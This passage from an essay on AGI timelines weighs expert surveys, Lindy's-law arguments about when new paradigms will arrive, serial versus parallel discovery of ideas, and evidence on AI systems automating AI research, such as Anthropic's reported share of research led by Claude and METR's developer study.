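Most AI researchers outside those companies seem to think scaling isn't enough. In 2025 a panel organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question's wording is ambiguous. Someone might answer "unlikely" because they think AI needs a theory of intelligence, or because they expect one more change as modest as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning models count as a current approach. The question didn't ask how long the missing ideas would take to find, so a person who expected both a new paradigm and AGI by 2030 could have voted with the majority.

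Surveys about dates can give inconsistent answers. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Since an occupation is made of tasks, it's hard to see why the second event should come 69 years after the first.

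The answers also depended on whether the survey gave years and asked for probabilities or gave probabilities and asked for years. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) cites this as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. Forecasts from explicit models aren't necessarily more stable. The same update says improvements to its own model shifted its median date for fully automated coding by about three to five years, more than new evidence about AI did.

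The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, their median date was 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The surveys are decent evidence that many researchers expect to need new ideas, but poor evidence of how many ideas are needed.

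### What would happen if scaling stalled

Even if ideas are missing, it may not follow that human-level AI is far off. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He supposes that AGI requires an advance as important as the transformer. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so he guesses a median wait of another nine years for the next such advance. This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. The same rule gives sixteen years for an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

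Lindy's law is the Median Group formula with the exponent set to 1 and *T* set to the time since the last advance. For an advance as big as the transformer, *T* is 9, which gives a 25% chance of another within three years. For one as big as deep learning, *T* is 16, which gives a 25% chance of another within about five years. Alexander thinks these waits are, if anything, too long, because the field now has far more researchers and AI may soon help them. A new paradigm could also mature quickly, since companies already own the computers they would need to scale it up.

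The same formula and the same field therefore give a median of nine years or of well over a thousand. The Median Group estimates when people will have every necessary insight, while Alexander estimates only when the next big one will arrive. His answer is the right one if only one advance is missing. With *T* at 9, the chance of one advance within five years is 36%. If two are missing and people can't begin looking for the second until they have the first, the chance of getting both in that time is about 8%.

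Alexander also has an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks companies have little reason to take risks on new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try proposals that researchers have already made, and after a few months of confusion one would succeed. Progress would then continue from where language models had stalled. The field's history offers some support, since reasoning models appeared around the time people began to worry that larger pretraining runs were disappointing.

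But the argument depends on a good enough proposal already existing. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that companies might have trouble identifying it, because a method's advantage may appear only in large, expensive training runs. A company with enormous computing power, however, would get most of that advantage at once, which nobody could have done with the transformer in 2017. So an idea could go unrecognised for years and then transform AI within months.

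Benson-Tilsen had already argued that extra people do little to speed up deep ideas that must come one after another. Suppose, for example, that ten ideas are missing and each takes two years on average. If people must find them one after another, the chance of having all ten within five years is 0.03%. If a separate team can work on each from the start, the chance is 42%. Redirecting thousands of researchers would therefore help a great deal if the ideas can be pursued in parallel, but hardly at all if they must be found in sequence.

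Alexander's list of landmarks seems to show discovery speeding up. The multi-layer network dates from 1967, deep learning from 2010, the transformer from 2017, training on human preferences from 2022 and long reasoning from 2024. The gaps shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. However, the later items also look smaller, and people tend to remember recent advances that a historian in 2060 might leave out. Benson-Tilsen could say that the field has become very fast at finding ideas that need little time. The list doesn't show that it has become faster at finding ideas that require long work.

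### AI systems as researchers

AI could add more effort than any company could hire. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have finished only about 1.35 times as fast.

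That same month, OpenAI announced that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test are further evidence of AI's limits. AI now does a large part of the engineering, but there is much less evidence that it chooses good research directions.

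Companies' impressions of their own productivity are less reliable than measurements. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people could still be wrong about the size of the benefit.

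Whether progress would keep accelerating depends partly on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If AI systems that are twice as good at research can more than double software quality again before ideas become harder to find, progress speeds up. Otherwise, the acceleration fades. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports estimates on both sides of this threshold. Ho notes that some of them probably underestimate how fast software is improving, and correcting this would make acceleration more likely. But they also leave out ideas that help only at scale. If most of the gains need larger training runs, a shortage of chips would soon limit automated researchers.

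Data could be another limit, because AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job before it could do them all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow an acceleration without preventing it. Ryan Greenblatt made the related point that much of the improvement in training text in Patel and Han's experiment came from work an automated researcher could do by trial, such as filtering the text in a new way, training a model on the result and measuring its performance.

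Automated researchers would do best at this kind of search, where experiments are small and quickly scored. They could have found the transformer this way, since it was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest comparisons. They would miss any idea that makes small models worse but large ones better, unless someone funded a test at full size.
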